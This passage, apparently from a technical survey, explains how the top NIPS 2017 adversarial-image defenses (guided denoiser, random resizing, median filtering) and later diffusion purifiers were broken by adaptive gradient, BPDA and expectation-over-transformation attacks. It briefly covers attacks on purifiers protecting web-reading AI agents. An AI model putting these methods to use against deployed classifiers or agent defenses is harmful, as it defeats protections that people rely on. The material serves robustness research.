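Since an attack only adds a faint pattern to a clean photograph, an obvious defense is to remove it. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one and $\hat{x}$ the denoiser's output. A conventional denoiser learns from pairs of clean and attacked images to make the difference in pixels small:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

Liao and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt images lost so much fine detail that an ordinary Inception v3 classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

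They then switched to a U-net. One half of a U-net shrinks the image in stages into ever coarser maps of features, and the other half enlarges these maps again. At each scale, a direct connection carries fine detail across from the first half to the second. TSAIL's version also outputs only an estimate of the noise, $d(x')$, which the program subtracts from the input:

$$\hat{x} = D(x') = x' - d(x')$$

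The network therefore never has to redraw the photograph, and clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%.

To test the U-net, Liao and colleagues generated adversarial images by attacking Inception v3 without its denoiser, then ran the images through the denoiser and the classifier. At ε = 16, these images differed from the originals by about 11 levels per colour value on average, and denoising reduced the difference to about 4. But accuracy was only 13.8%, slightly lower than the 14.4% for a classifier with no defense.

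A rough calculation shows how this can happen. In the earlier whole-photograph example, an FGSM step of 4 levels raised the loss by 10.8. If a denoiser removes 60% of every change, the remaining changes of 1.6 levels all push the loss upward. Together they raise it by 4.3, which leaves the right label with a probability of about 1.4%. Random changes of 1.6 levels would mostly cancel and typically shift the loss by less than 0.01.

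Liao and colleagues measured the effect inside the network. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, the relative disturbance that an altered image $x_p$ causes there is

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

They averaged this over 30 attacked images. After pixel denoising, the disturbance was small at the input but grew from layer to layer, which they called error amplification. At the top layer, it was nearly as large as in attacked images with no denoising and far larger than in images with random noise.

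Their other figures support the view that the pattern of the residue matters more than its size. The U-net changed clean photographs by nearly 4 levels per value, almost as much as the residue it left on attacked ones, yet the classifier still labelled three quarters of the clean photographs correctly. The autoencoder left a pixel error of about 9 levels on attacked images at ε = 16, more than twice the U-net's, but the classifier labelled 36.7% of its outputs correctly. The autoencoder's narrow middle layer probably destroyed much of the attack's pattern along with the photograph's detail.

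### Training on the classifier's response

The remedy was to measure the denoiser's error near the top of the classifier, where the harm appears:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

During training, the clean image and the denoised one each pass through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The gradient of the loss runs back through the classifier into the denoiser and adjusts only the denoiser's weights. Liao and colleagues built three variants on the same U-net:

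- **Feature-guided.** The loss compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, just before the network condenses them into scores.
- **Logit-guided.** The loss compares the logits.
- **Label-guided.** The loss is the ordinary classification loss on the denoised image. Unlike the other two, this variant needs the true labels.

The team trained the denoiser on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class, attacking each photograph in seven ways. Four attacks used FGSM, computed on Inception v3, on Inception-ResNet-v2, on a ResNet, and on all three together. The other three used iterative FGSM on all three models together, with two, four and eight steps. Each attack used a random perturbation limit between 1 and 16. Training took at most 30 passes through the resulting 210,000 images. Ensemble adversarial training of an Inception v3 had taken about 200 passes through 1.2 million photographs,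 nearly 40 times as many images in total.

The table gives accuracy on 10,000 other photographs. The first pair of attack columns holds the images made on the undefended classifier, and the second pair holds images made on Inception v4, which had no part in the training:

| Defense | No attack | Undefended classifier, ε = 4 | Undefended classifier, ε = 16 | Inception v4, ε = 4 | Inception v4, ε = 16 |
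|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

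Changing the loss while keeping the same U-net raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 13.8% to 69.2% and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only half a percentage point. Liao and colleagues used the logit-guided variant for their further experiments because it best balanced accuracy on attacked and clean images. The label-guided denoiser did slightly better on images attacked at ε = 4 than on clean ones. It may have learned to use hints about the true label in the attack's pattern, a known effect with FGSM.

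The attacks on the undefended classifier were FGSM on Inception v3 and four-step iterative FGSM on the three merged networks. The training data included both attacks, applied to other photographs, so these columns show how well the denoiser handled attacks it was trained on. The Inception v4 columns are a fairer test, although the methods were still FGSM and its four-step version.

The denoiser did less well in a harder test. Liao and colleagues merged five networks, including the competition's baseline defense, and attacked them with eight steps of iterative FGSM. At ε = 16 the logit-guided denoiser kept 59.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained Inception v3 kept 59.3%. At ε = 4 the denoiser led by 1.6 points. Its lead was large only against one-step FGSM, where it reached 20 points at ε = 16, though they described the margin in this experiment as large. The competition's leading attacks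 resembled iterative FGSM.

The denoiser did generalize in other respects. One trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet, raising its accuracy on the first test at ε = 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself raised it to 72.9%. When Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on 750 of ImageNet's classes and tested it on the other 250, it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7%. It had evidently learned something about attack patterns that did not depend on what the photograph showed.

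### A denoiser that adds noise

The guided denoiser's output had more pixel noise than the attacked image it started from. To see where the noise came from, Liao and colleagues plotted the correction that each denoiser subtracted against the attack's true change, and fitted a line:

$$d(x') \approx k\,(x' - x)$$

A perfect denoiser would have a slope of $k = 1$ and no scatter. The pixel denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of each change. The logit-guided denoiser's slope was above 1, so it overcorrected, and its corrections scattered widely around the line.

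The pixel denoiser failed partly because its corrections were too small. When Liao and colleagues doubled them, which brought the slope close to 1, accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Doubling closed about two thirds of the gap to the logit-guided denoiser, so something besides the slope accounts for the rest.

They concluded that the guided denoiser cancels some of the attack's pattern and also adds a pattern of its own that makes the image easier to classify correctly, so they called it an "anti-adversarial transformer." Training the denoiser had left the classifier's weights unchanged, so the classifier still reacted strongly to faint patterns. The added pattern can help only because of this sensitivity, which attackers also exploit. The defense depended on the denoiser producing the right correction for every image it received, and nobody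 had yet tried to find images for which it would produce the wrong one.

### The version TSAIL submitted

The competition entry used four public classifiers: an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, plus an ordinary ResNet-152 and an ordinary ResNeXt-101. Each had its own feature-guided denoiser. The program averaged the four sets of logits and chose the label with the highest score:

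$$F(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} f_k\bigl(D_k(x)\bigr)$$

In the team's tests with two classifiers, giving each its own denoiser had worked best. At ε = 16, on adversarial images made using undefended networks, this gave 73.4% accuracy. Sharing one denoiser gave 71.3%, and averaging the outputs of two denoisers before classification gave 67.6%.

For this version TSAIL also replaced the training images. It took 15,000 photographs and made 14 versions of each, all at ε = 16:

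| Kind of version | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
| The clean photograph, unchanged | 1 |
| Random noise, with every colour value moved up or down by 16 | 1 |
| FGSM on one, two or three merged networks | 3 |
| Iterative FGSM with two, four or eight equal steps, on seven or eight merged networks | 5 |
| Iterative FGSM with four shrinking steps, on eight merged networks | 1 |
| A series of increasingly strong attacks on eight merged networks, stopping once one fooled them all | 3 |

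Twelve of the 14 were therefore real attacks, and nine of these were iterative attacks on seven or eight networks at once. TSAIL combined the same eight networks in its own non-targeted attack, according to Kurakin and colleagues' list of surrogates.

This choice of training data probably explains much of the 95.3% average score. Most entrants ran iterative gradient attacks on several of the same public networks, so the denoiser had been trained on attacks similar to most of those it faced. But the training data included no attacks generated by a trained network of the kind iwiwi submitted, and Liao and colleagues suggested adding such attacks in future. The 11.8% worst-case score shows that at least one entry produced images that the denoisers usually failed to correct.

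### One network from end to end

The tests on the undefended classifier, which Liao and colleagues called white-box, were the oblivious attacks mentioned earlier: they took the gradient as if the denoiser did not exist. An adaptive attacker includes the denoiser, which takes only the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{x'} J\bigl(f(D(x')), y\bigr) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\bigl(f(\hat{x}), y\bigr) = \left(I - \frac{\partial d}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\bigl(f(\hat{x}), y\bigr)$$

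The factor on the right is the classifier's ordinary gradient, taken at the denoised image. The matrix on the left gives how much each colour value of the denoised image changes when the attacker changes each input value. An oblivious attack leaves out the matrix and takes the classifier's gradient at the input image instead of the denoised one.

Nothing in the denoiser obstructs this calculation. It consists of convolutions, normalization, rectifiers (which replace negative numbers with zero), resizing and addition, all of which pass gradients back, and it involves no randomness. TSAIL's training already ran gradients through the classifier and into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the calculation back to the pixels. Standard software does this automatically, without writing out the matrix.

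A small example shows what the missing factor can hide. Take two neighbouring colour values, A and B, with ε = 4, and a toy denoiser that replaces both with their average. The classifier's loss rises by 0.03 for each level of A and falls by 0.02 for each level of B:

| Attack | Slope at A | Slope at B | Change to A | Change to B | Effect on the loss after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | +0.03 | −0.02 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
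| Adaptive | +0.005 | +0.005 | +4 | +4 | +0.04 |

The oblivious attack moves A and B in opposite directions, so the averaging cancels both changes. The adaptive attack uses the direction that averaging doesn't cancel. The denoiser still offers some lasting protection in this toy case, because the loss would have risen by 0.20 without it. Testing with an oblivious attack can't show how much lasting protection a real denoiser provides, because the denoiser would appear completely successful whether it provided any or not.

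The same reasoning applies to the submitted ensemble. Its gradient is the average of four such products, followed by the usual gradient of the loss, so an attacker needs more memory and computing time but no new method.

### Two white-box breaks

Uesato and colleagues treated a denoiser and its classifier as a single network and ran projected gradient descent on the whole. In place of the usual loss they lowered the margin, the logit of the true label minus the largest logit among the other labels:

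$$m(x')_{y} - \max_{j \neq y} m(x')_{j}$$

Here $m$ is the defended model, and the image is misclassified once the margin falls below zero. The attack stopped after 100 steps or once the margin fell below −5. On 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images at ε = 2, the defended model's accuracy was 75% against examples made on the undefended classifier and 0% against the end-to-end attack.

Athalye and Carlini repeated the test in 2018 with the ordinary classification loss, at ε = 4. Unmodified projected gradient descent again reduced accuracy to 0%. Their targeted examples, with randomly chosen labels, succeeded every time. TSAIL's original targeted attack had never done so in Sharma and colleagues' black-box tests.

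Earlier work had given reason to expect this result. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier. Uesato and colleagues point out that this defense also stopped attackers who ignored the autoencoder, but that the combined network was more vulnerable to a white-box attack than the classifier alone.

Unlike the one-step adversarial training described earlier, the guided denoiser did not mask its gradients, and the most standard attack succeeded against it as soon as someone used those gradients. In their report on the competition, Kurakin and colleagues similarly wrote that cleaning the input fails against an attacker who knows about it but can be effective in a black-box setting, and they cited TSAIL's entry as their example.

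### Which version the attacks broke

The 95.3% belongs to four classifiers with four denoisers. The 0% figures may not.

Uesato and colleagues describe their model as a replication with one denoiser and one classifier. They say their loss compares logits, whereas the submission's loss compared features. Their 75% accuracy under an oblivious attack also fits a single pair better than an ensemble. Liao and colleagues measured 75.2% for one logit-guided pair at ε = 4, and 77.4% for an ensemble of just two. This evidence strongly suggests that Uesato and colleagues broke the single-model form of the published method.

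It is less clear how many networks Athalye and Carlini attacked. They analyzed the developers' own implementation, using TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, a release of code and trained weights labelled as the winning submission. Their modified copy, also called *Guided-Denoise*, contains the attack and instructions to run it from a folder named "nips_deploy", which suggests they attacked the competition system. But neither the instructions nor the accompanying note gives the number of networks. RobustML, a community list of defenses and their claimed accuracies, records the guided denoiser at 75% both with and without an attack at ε = 4, which again matches a single pair.

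The two breaks therefore show that the guided denoiser gives no protection against an attacker who knows it, and one of them shows this for weights TSAIL released. They do not show that the complete four-classifier entry scored 0%. There is little reason to expect that it would have held up, since averaging leaves the whole system differentiable and none of the four denoisers had trained against end-to-end attacks. Still, the 95% and 0% scores come from different photographs and attackers, and probably from different versions of the defense.

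### Cleaning inputs since 2018

Other defenses of the period cleaned their inputs in ways that blocked the gradient, and they did little better. Pixel Deflection replaced random pixels with nearby ones and then smoothed the result. Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 4 with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forward but substitutes a simpler, differentiable function when computing the gradient.

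PixelDefend moved an image toward pixel values that were more probable under a generative model, a network trained to model how natural images look. Uesato and colleagues lowered PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 75% to 10% at ε = 8. Their attack estimated gradients by comparing the margin at pairs of images shifted in opposite random directions, and used no gradients from the defense itself.

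Denoising has worked better in a network that is also adversarially trained. Xie (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, built denoising operations into the layers of such a network, which kept 42.6% accuracy under a 2,000-step white-box attack. It also won the defense track of CAAD 2018 with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers, where an image counted as correct only if every attack on it failed.

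Most recent work on cleaning inputs, now usually called purification, relies on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The best-known method is DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first mixes the attacked image with random noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more noise. The noise is meant to hide the attack's pattern while leaving the main content of the picture visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged, as TSAIL's denoiser does, but it doesn't need examples of attacks for its training.

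DiffPure is much harder to test. The attacker must compute a gradient through dozens of passes of a large network, which can exceed the available memory, and the random noise makes each run different. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original tests used AutoAttack with an estimated gradient and found 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion purifier, warns that estimating gradients this way can overstate robustness.

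*ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests insufficient and computed the full gradient. To save memory, it recalculated intermediate results when needed instead of storing them all. It also averaged each step's gradient over many random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table sets the original figure beside later ones on CIFAR-10. The attacks and classifiers differ, so the rows are not points on a single scale:

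| Purifier | Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack with estimated gradients | 70.6% |
| DiffPure | 200 steps, each averaged over 20 random runs | 42.2% |
| ADBM's own purifier | 200 steps, each averaged over 20 random runs | 47.7% |
| Diffusion purifier with a random sampler (DDPM) | Random draws fixed | 16.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with a mostly deterministic sampler (DDIM) | Random draws fixed | 5.0% |
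| A DiffPure variant, and one-step denoising | Smooth changes with no per-pixel limit | 0.0% |

The four middle rows come from a comparison in *PurSAMERE* (2026). The figures with fixed random draws are the most relevant to how these defenses work. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced this kind of test and concluded that diffusion purifiers hardly remove adversarial patterns and instead owe their robustness to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding an effective direction. Training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations raised the DDIM figure from 5.0% to 39.2% but barely changed the DDPM figure.

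The 0.0% in the last row comes from DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes resembling the variation in natural images. *TARO* (2026) reports this result and a much better one for its own purifier. DiffBreak does not limit the change in each colour value to a fixed ε, so this result does not show that the same purifiers would fall to zero under the competition's rules.

A defense's measured robustness can depend on how much effort goes into the adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier using gradients from a U-net. Accuracy stayed at 69%, which the researchers took as a sign that the gradients were useless. They then attacked 64 images that the defense classified correctly, this time computing the gradient through the entire defense. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 of 100 steps. This second attack used two high-end graphics processors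 for two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image, compared with the five seconds that the 2017 rules allowed.

That expense also limits the evidence in favour of newer purifiers. *NADD* reports its robust accuracy on 512 images, with gradients averaged over 20 random runs. *PurSAMERE* removes the randomness and reports 67.9% on CIFAR-10 after 200 steps of BPDA, compared with DiffPure's 42.2%. But BPDA only approximates the purifier's gradient, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. A full-gradient attack could lower the *PurSAMERE* figure. *FlowPure* (2025) notes that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, and names DiffHammer as the leading attack. DiffHammer looks for the random runs on which a purifier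 is weakest.

Keeping the purifier secret may no longer help much either. Wang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent through one diffusion purifier and its classifier, then tried the images on eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier, ranging from simple filters and JPEG compression to recent diffusion methods. At ε = 4 the images fooled these defenses 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries or gradients from the purifiers under attack. The attacker knew the classifier, so this is a weaker form of secrecy than the competition enforced. The setup resembles TSAIL's "white-box" tests, where the attacker had the classifier but not the denoiser, and where the guided denoiser had looked strong. But Wang and colleagues' attacker expected some kind of purifier and optimized the images against a substitute.

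Developers now also place purifiers in front of AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this use on 60 pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know the defense and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

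## Random resizing and median filtering: the second- and fourth-place defenses

TSAIL trained a network to correct each image, while the teams in second and fourth place put simple image operations in front of publicly available, adversarially trained networks and did no training themselves. The second-place team, iyswim, randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the baseline defense. It scored 92.4%, compared with 77.3% for the baseline alone. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed as erko, came fourth with 91.2% using a small median filter.

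### Resizing and padding at random

Iterative attacks fit their changes closely to one network, so a slight shift in the image's scale or position may spoil the pattern. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, built iyswim's defense on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Enlarge the 299 by 299 image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ chosen at random from 299 to 330.
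2. Place it at a random position on a canvas of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the border with zeros.
3. Classify the result with an unmodified network.

An image of side $r$ fits in $331 - r + 1$ positions across the canvas and as many down it. The total number of patterns is therefore

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

The submitted version used only sizes from 310 to 330, according to the team's code release, *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues. That leaves $22^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 3{,}794$ patterns. The program also flipped each copy with probability one half, which doubles the number to 7,588. It then averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns. The extra work raised the median time per batch from the baseline's 17 seconds to 126 seconds.

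ImageNet networks tolerate small changes in size and position, so the defense only slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues tested it on 5,000 photographs that all their networks classified correctly. With random resizing and padding, the baseline still labelled 99.2% of them correctly, and an ordinary Inception v3 97.3%. Random changes to brightness, saturation, hue or contrast reduced accuracy even less but protected much less well. In slides with the same title as the paper, Xie, Wang and colleagues report that random noise, filtering and JPEG compression added little when combined with resizing and padding.

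### Attackers who knew about the randomization

The paper tests the defense against three attackers. The first doesn't know about the randomization and makes adversarial examples against the network alone. The second attacks one fixed pattern, meaning one combination of image size and position, with the image at its original size in the centre of the canvas. The third attacks 21 fixed patterns at once: four sizes, each in the four corners and the centre, plus an image enlarged to fill the whole canvas. The defense then picks its own patterns at random.

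The table gives the defended networks' accuracy. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) are iterative attacks that search for a small change, measured by the L2 norm, that produces a wrong label. The 21-pattern test used 500 of the 5,000 photographs.

| Network behind the randomization | Attack | Unaware attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | FGSM, ε = 2 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
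| Inception v3 | FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception v3 | DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception v3 | C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| The baseline | FGSM, ε = 2 | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| The baseline | FGSM, ε = 10 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| The baseline | DeepFool | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| The baseline | C&W | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

The iterative attacks worked well on the patterns they targeted. C&W reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but only to 62.9% on newly drawn ones. Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples, especially those from iterative attacks, rarely transfer from one pattern to another.

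The choice of attacks made the defense look stronger than it was, though. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two labels, so its images lie just past that boundary and a slight disturbance can push them back. Random brightness changes alone restored the right label for 79.4% of the DeepFool images on Inception v3, and for 34.5% of the C&W images.

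FGSM was a poor test of the baseline for a different reason. Without any randomization, the baseline's accuracy under FGSM rose from 84.4% at ε = 2 to 90.2% at ε = 10, even though a larger ε gives the attacker strictly more options. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when increasing ε does not make an attack more successful. The paper's experiments also left out iterative FGSM, the kind of attack most competitors submitted.

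One experiment suggests that the protection did not come from randomness. The researchers resized the images to 330 by 330 pixels, which leaves only four possible positions on the canvas. They attacked three of the positions and always defended with the fourth, so the defense involved no chance. C&W reduced the baseline's accuracy to 2.4% on the three attacked positions, but accuracy on the fourth was 98.2%, so a one-pixel mismatch between the attacked network and the defended one was enough to protect it. Since competitors could neither study nor query the defense, 30 fixed patterns would probably have worked about as well as 30 random ones.

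In their slides, Xie and colleagues describe the competition as a white-box test of their entry, because almost all the top attack teams used the public baseline as a surrogate. But those teams attacked the baseline without the resizing and padding in front of it, so their attacks were oblivious to that defense.

Xie and colleagues named a stronger test, an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and "may not even converge".

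### Expectation over transformation

An attacker does not have to process every pattern to attack them all. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and others introduced in 2017, raises the average loss over the defense's random choices. If $t$ is a pattern drawn from the set $T$ and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[J(f(t(x')), y)\bigr]$$

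The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random sample of $k$ patterns gives an estimate of it:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[J(f(t(x')), y)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} J(f(t_i(x')), y)$$

The attacker draws new random sizes and positions at every step. Each gradient estimate is rough, but the errors differ from step to step and largely cancel over many steps. Ordinary training relies on the same principle when it uses small batches to estimate a gradient over millions of photographs. The attacker needs to know the range of sizes and positions, but not which ones the defense will use.

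An example with four patterns, two colour values and invented slopes shows how this differs from attacking a fixed pattern. Raising value A increases the loss under every pattern, while the effect of value B depends on the pattern. The limit is ε = 4:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at A | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Slope at B | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
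| Change in loss if the attack follows pattern 1 (A up, B up) | +0.24 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Change in loss if the attack follows the average (A up, B down) | 0 | +0.24 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.16 |

The attack on pattern 1 works well on that pattern but does almost nothing on the others. The attack on the average does worse on pattern 1 but doubles the expected damage. A researcher who saw only the first attack would conclude that the random choice of pattern protects the network.

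A set of 21 fixed patterns has the same weakness. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so an attack can easily find changes that work on those 21 patterns and few others. Athalye and colleagues found that the 21-pattern attack did overfit in this way. Drawing new patterns at every step prevents this overfitting, because a change that helps with only one pattern does not help at the next step.

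Sangxia Huang's second-place attack had already averaged gradients over random distortions during the competition, but its purpose was to improve transfer rather than to defeat a particular defense.

### Two breaks of the randomization

Athalye and colleagues applied expectation over transformation to an Inception v3 network defended by random resizing and padding. With ε at about 8, accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the attack could make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label on every image. The attack counted as successful on an image only if the network misclassified it in all 10 random draws of the resizing and padding. If the network still gave the right label under just 5% of the resizing and padding patterns, the attack would have a 40% chance of failing this test, so an accuracy of 0.0% means that hardly any pattern gave protection.

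For comparison, Athalye and colleagues cite 32.8%, the lowest accuracy for Inception v3 in the defenders' own tests. That figure comes from FGSM on 21 patterns at ε = 10, so the new attack lowered accuracy much further under a slightly smaller perturbation limit.

Uesato and colleagues tested the same idea at ε = 2. They first repeated the 21-pattern attack, which left 36% accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They then used a new random pattern for each gradient step to lower the expected margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, and accuracy fell to about 1%.

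Their attacks ran for at most 100 steps. If each step used a single pattern, as their description suggests, the attack needed no more than about 100 gradients per photograph. The attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible would then have needed about as much computation as TSAIL's winning non-targeted attack, which computed 80 gradients per photograph.

Athalye and colleagues also objected in principle to counting the computation an attack requires as protection. In their view, a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attack succeeds equally often.

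### The combination that competed

Both teams that broke randomization tested it without the adversarially trained network that iyswim used in the competition. Athalye and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each defensive idea separately, even when the published defense combined several. The 0% and 1% results were therefore not measured on the entry that scored 92.4%.

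Xie and colleagues' own 21-pattern test did cover the combination, which kept 86.1% accuracy against C&W, but the test had the weakness of all attacks on a fixed set. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, provides a better test because it turned their defense into an attack. At each step, with probability 0.4, the attack randomly resized and padded the image before computing the gradient.

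They rebuilt the top three defenses and attacked them under the competition's limits. The attacks took ten steps on the eight networks that TSAIL had used as surrogates, including the baseline. The results cover the third-place entry by Anil Thomas, which according to the paper applied a series of transformations such as JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

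| Attack | The baseline alone | iyswim's defense | Anil Thomas's defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 96.4% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| With random resizing and padding | 90.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| With momentum | 95.4% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| With both | 92.4% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

iyswim's random patterns lowered the success rate of plain iterative FGSM by 61 percentage points, but by only 23 once the attack used momentum and similar patterns. This stronger attack was still not fully adaptive, since it had to fool eight networks at once and drew few random patterns in its ten steps. It also worked well on Thomas's defense, whose transformations differed considerably from those in the attack.

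The strongest attack result against iyswim's actual entry is still the 90.5% success rate of Sharma and colleagues' 1,000-step targeted attack, although its perturbation limit was twice the competition's largest.

An adaptive attack on the combination within the competition's limits would very likely succeed on most images too. Expectation over transformation removes most of the protection that the random patterns add, and the baseline offers little resistance to iterative white-box attacks. In the original tests, C&W reduced the baseline's accuracy to 0.9% without randomization. The baseline's training also does not seem to hide its gradients much. Tramèr and colleagues tested two Inception v3 networks with the same kind of training and found that a two-step gradient attack did more damage than one with a random first step, which they took as evidence that the gradients were meaningful.

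Training the network and the random transformations together might be more promising. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tried this with a different random defense and found it ineffective because the attack used during training was too weak to produce useful examples. The results were better on CIFAR-10, but adversarially trained networks without randomness still outperformed the defense.

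In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue that random transformations of the input should not be expected to make a model more robust. They add that such defenses are hard to evaluate because they are complex and take a lot of computation. A random transformation can undo an attack only if the network responds differently to different transformations, but a useful classifier has to give a photograph the same label under all of them.

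### erko: a median filter

Berdibekov's defense passed each image through a median filter, then averaged the predictions of four public, adversarially trained networks. A median filter replaces each colour value with the median of the values in a small window, here 2 by 2 pixels. Suppose the values in a window are 119, 120, 120 and 122, so the median is 120. If an attack raises one of the 120s by 16, the values become 119, 122, 120 and 136, and the median rises by only 1, to 121.

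In the report by Kurakin and colleagues, Berdibekov tested the filter on images made with a modified C&W attack in which no colour value could change by more than 16. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified, first without the filter and then with it:

| Network under attack | Seven ordinary surrogates | The four adversarially trained networks | Nine surrogates of both kinds |
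|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary | 80.6% → 75.6% | 21.9% → 22.5% | 62.5% → 57.5% |
| The baseline | 23.8% → 30.6% | 94.4% → 30.6% | 95.0% → 39.4% |
| All four adversarially trained networks | 28.8% → 35.0% | 100% → 39.4% | 99.4% → 43.1% |

The filter helped greatly when the attacker had used the defending networks themselves as surrogates, as leading competitors did. When the surrogates were ordinary networks, the filter raised the error rate of adversarially trained networks by about six or seven points. It made little difference to Inception v4, and Berdibekov suspected that it was not really cleaning the images. A simpler explanation is that the filter made the defended networks differ from the attacked ones, much as a one-pixel shift did in iyswim's experiment.

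Berdibekov acknowledged that the test was "not exactly a white-box attack", because the attack program had run on the networks without the filter. An attacker who included the filter could still compute gradients, since a median depends directly on the one or two values in the middle of the window. The measured error rates are therefore only a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could achieve. They were high at ε = 16, but at ε = 2 the filter reduced the ensemble's error rate from 91.9% to 10.6%.

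In this test, with the filter in place, the baseline alone made fewer errors against every group of surrogates than the ensemble, which averages four networks. Berdibekov nevertheless reports that the ensemble gave the best results overall. The sample was apparently only 160 images, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

A median filter removes changes that vary from pixel to pixel, but not those that neighbouring pixels share. If an attack raises all four values in the example by 16, the median also rises by 16. Competitors developed attacks that made such smooth changes during the competition, and Berdibekov reports that they fooled defenses of this kind 50% to 60% of the time and transferred well. *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* explains that toshi-k's attacks also made smooth changes, but that their purpose was to improve transfer. In the final round, the most damaging attack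 fooled Berdibekov's defense on 70.8% of the images.

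## Later transfer attacks and the reuse of the competition's images

The white-box attacks of 2018 relied on knowledge that the competition had withheld from its attackers, so the defenses might still have worked in the setting they were built for, against attackers who could neither see nor query the model. Several later papers tested this by running new transfer attacks on the top three defenses, which they call HGD (TSAIL's guided denoiser), R&P (iyswim's random resizing and padding), and NIPS-r3 (Anil Thomas's third-place entry). By April 2019, one attack fooled each of the three on more than 80% of images at ε = 16.

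### Resizing the image before each gradient

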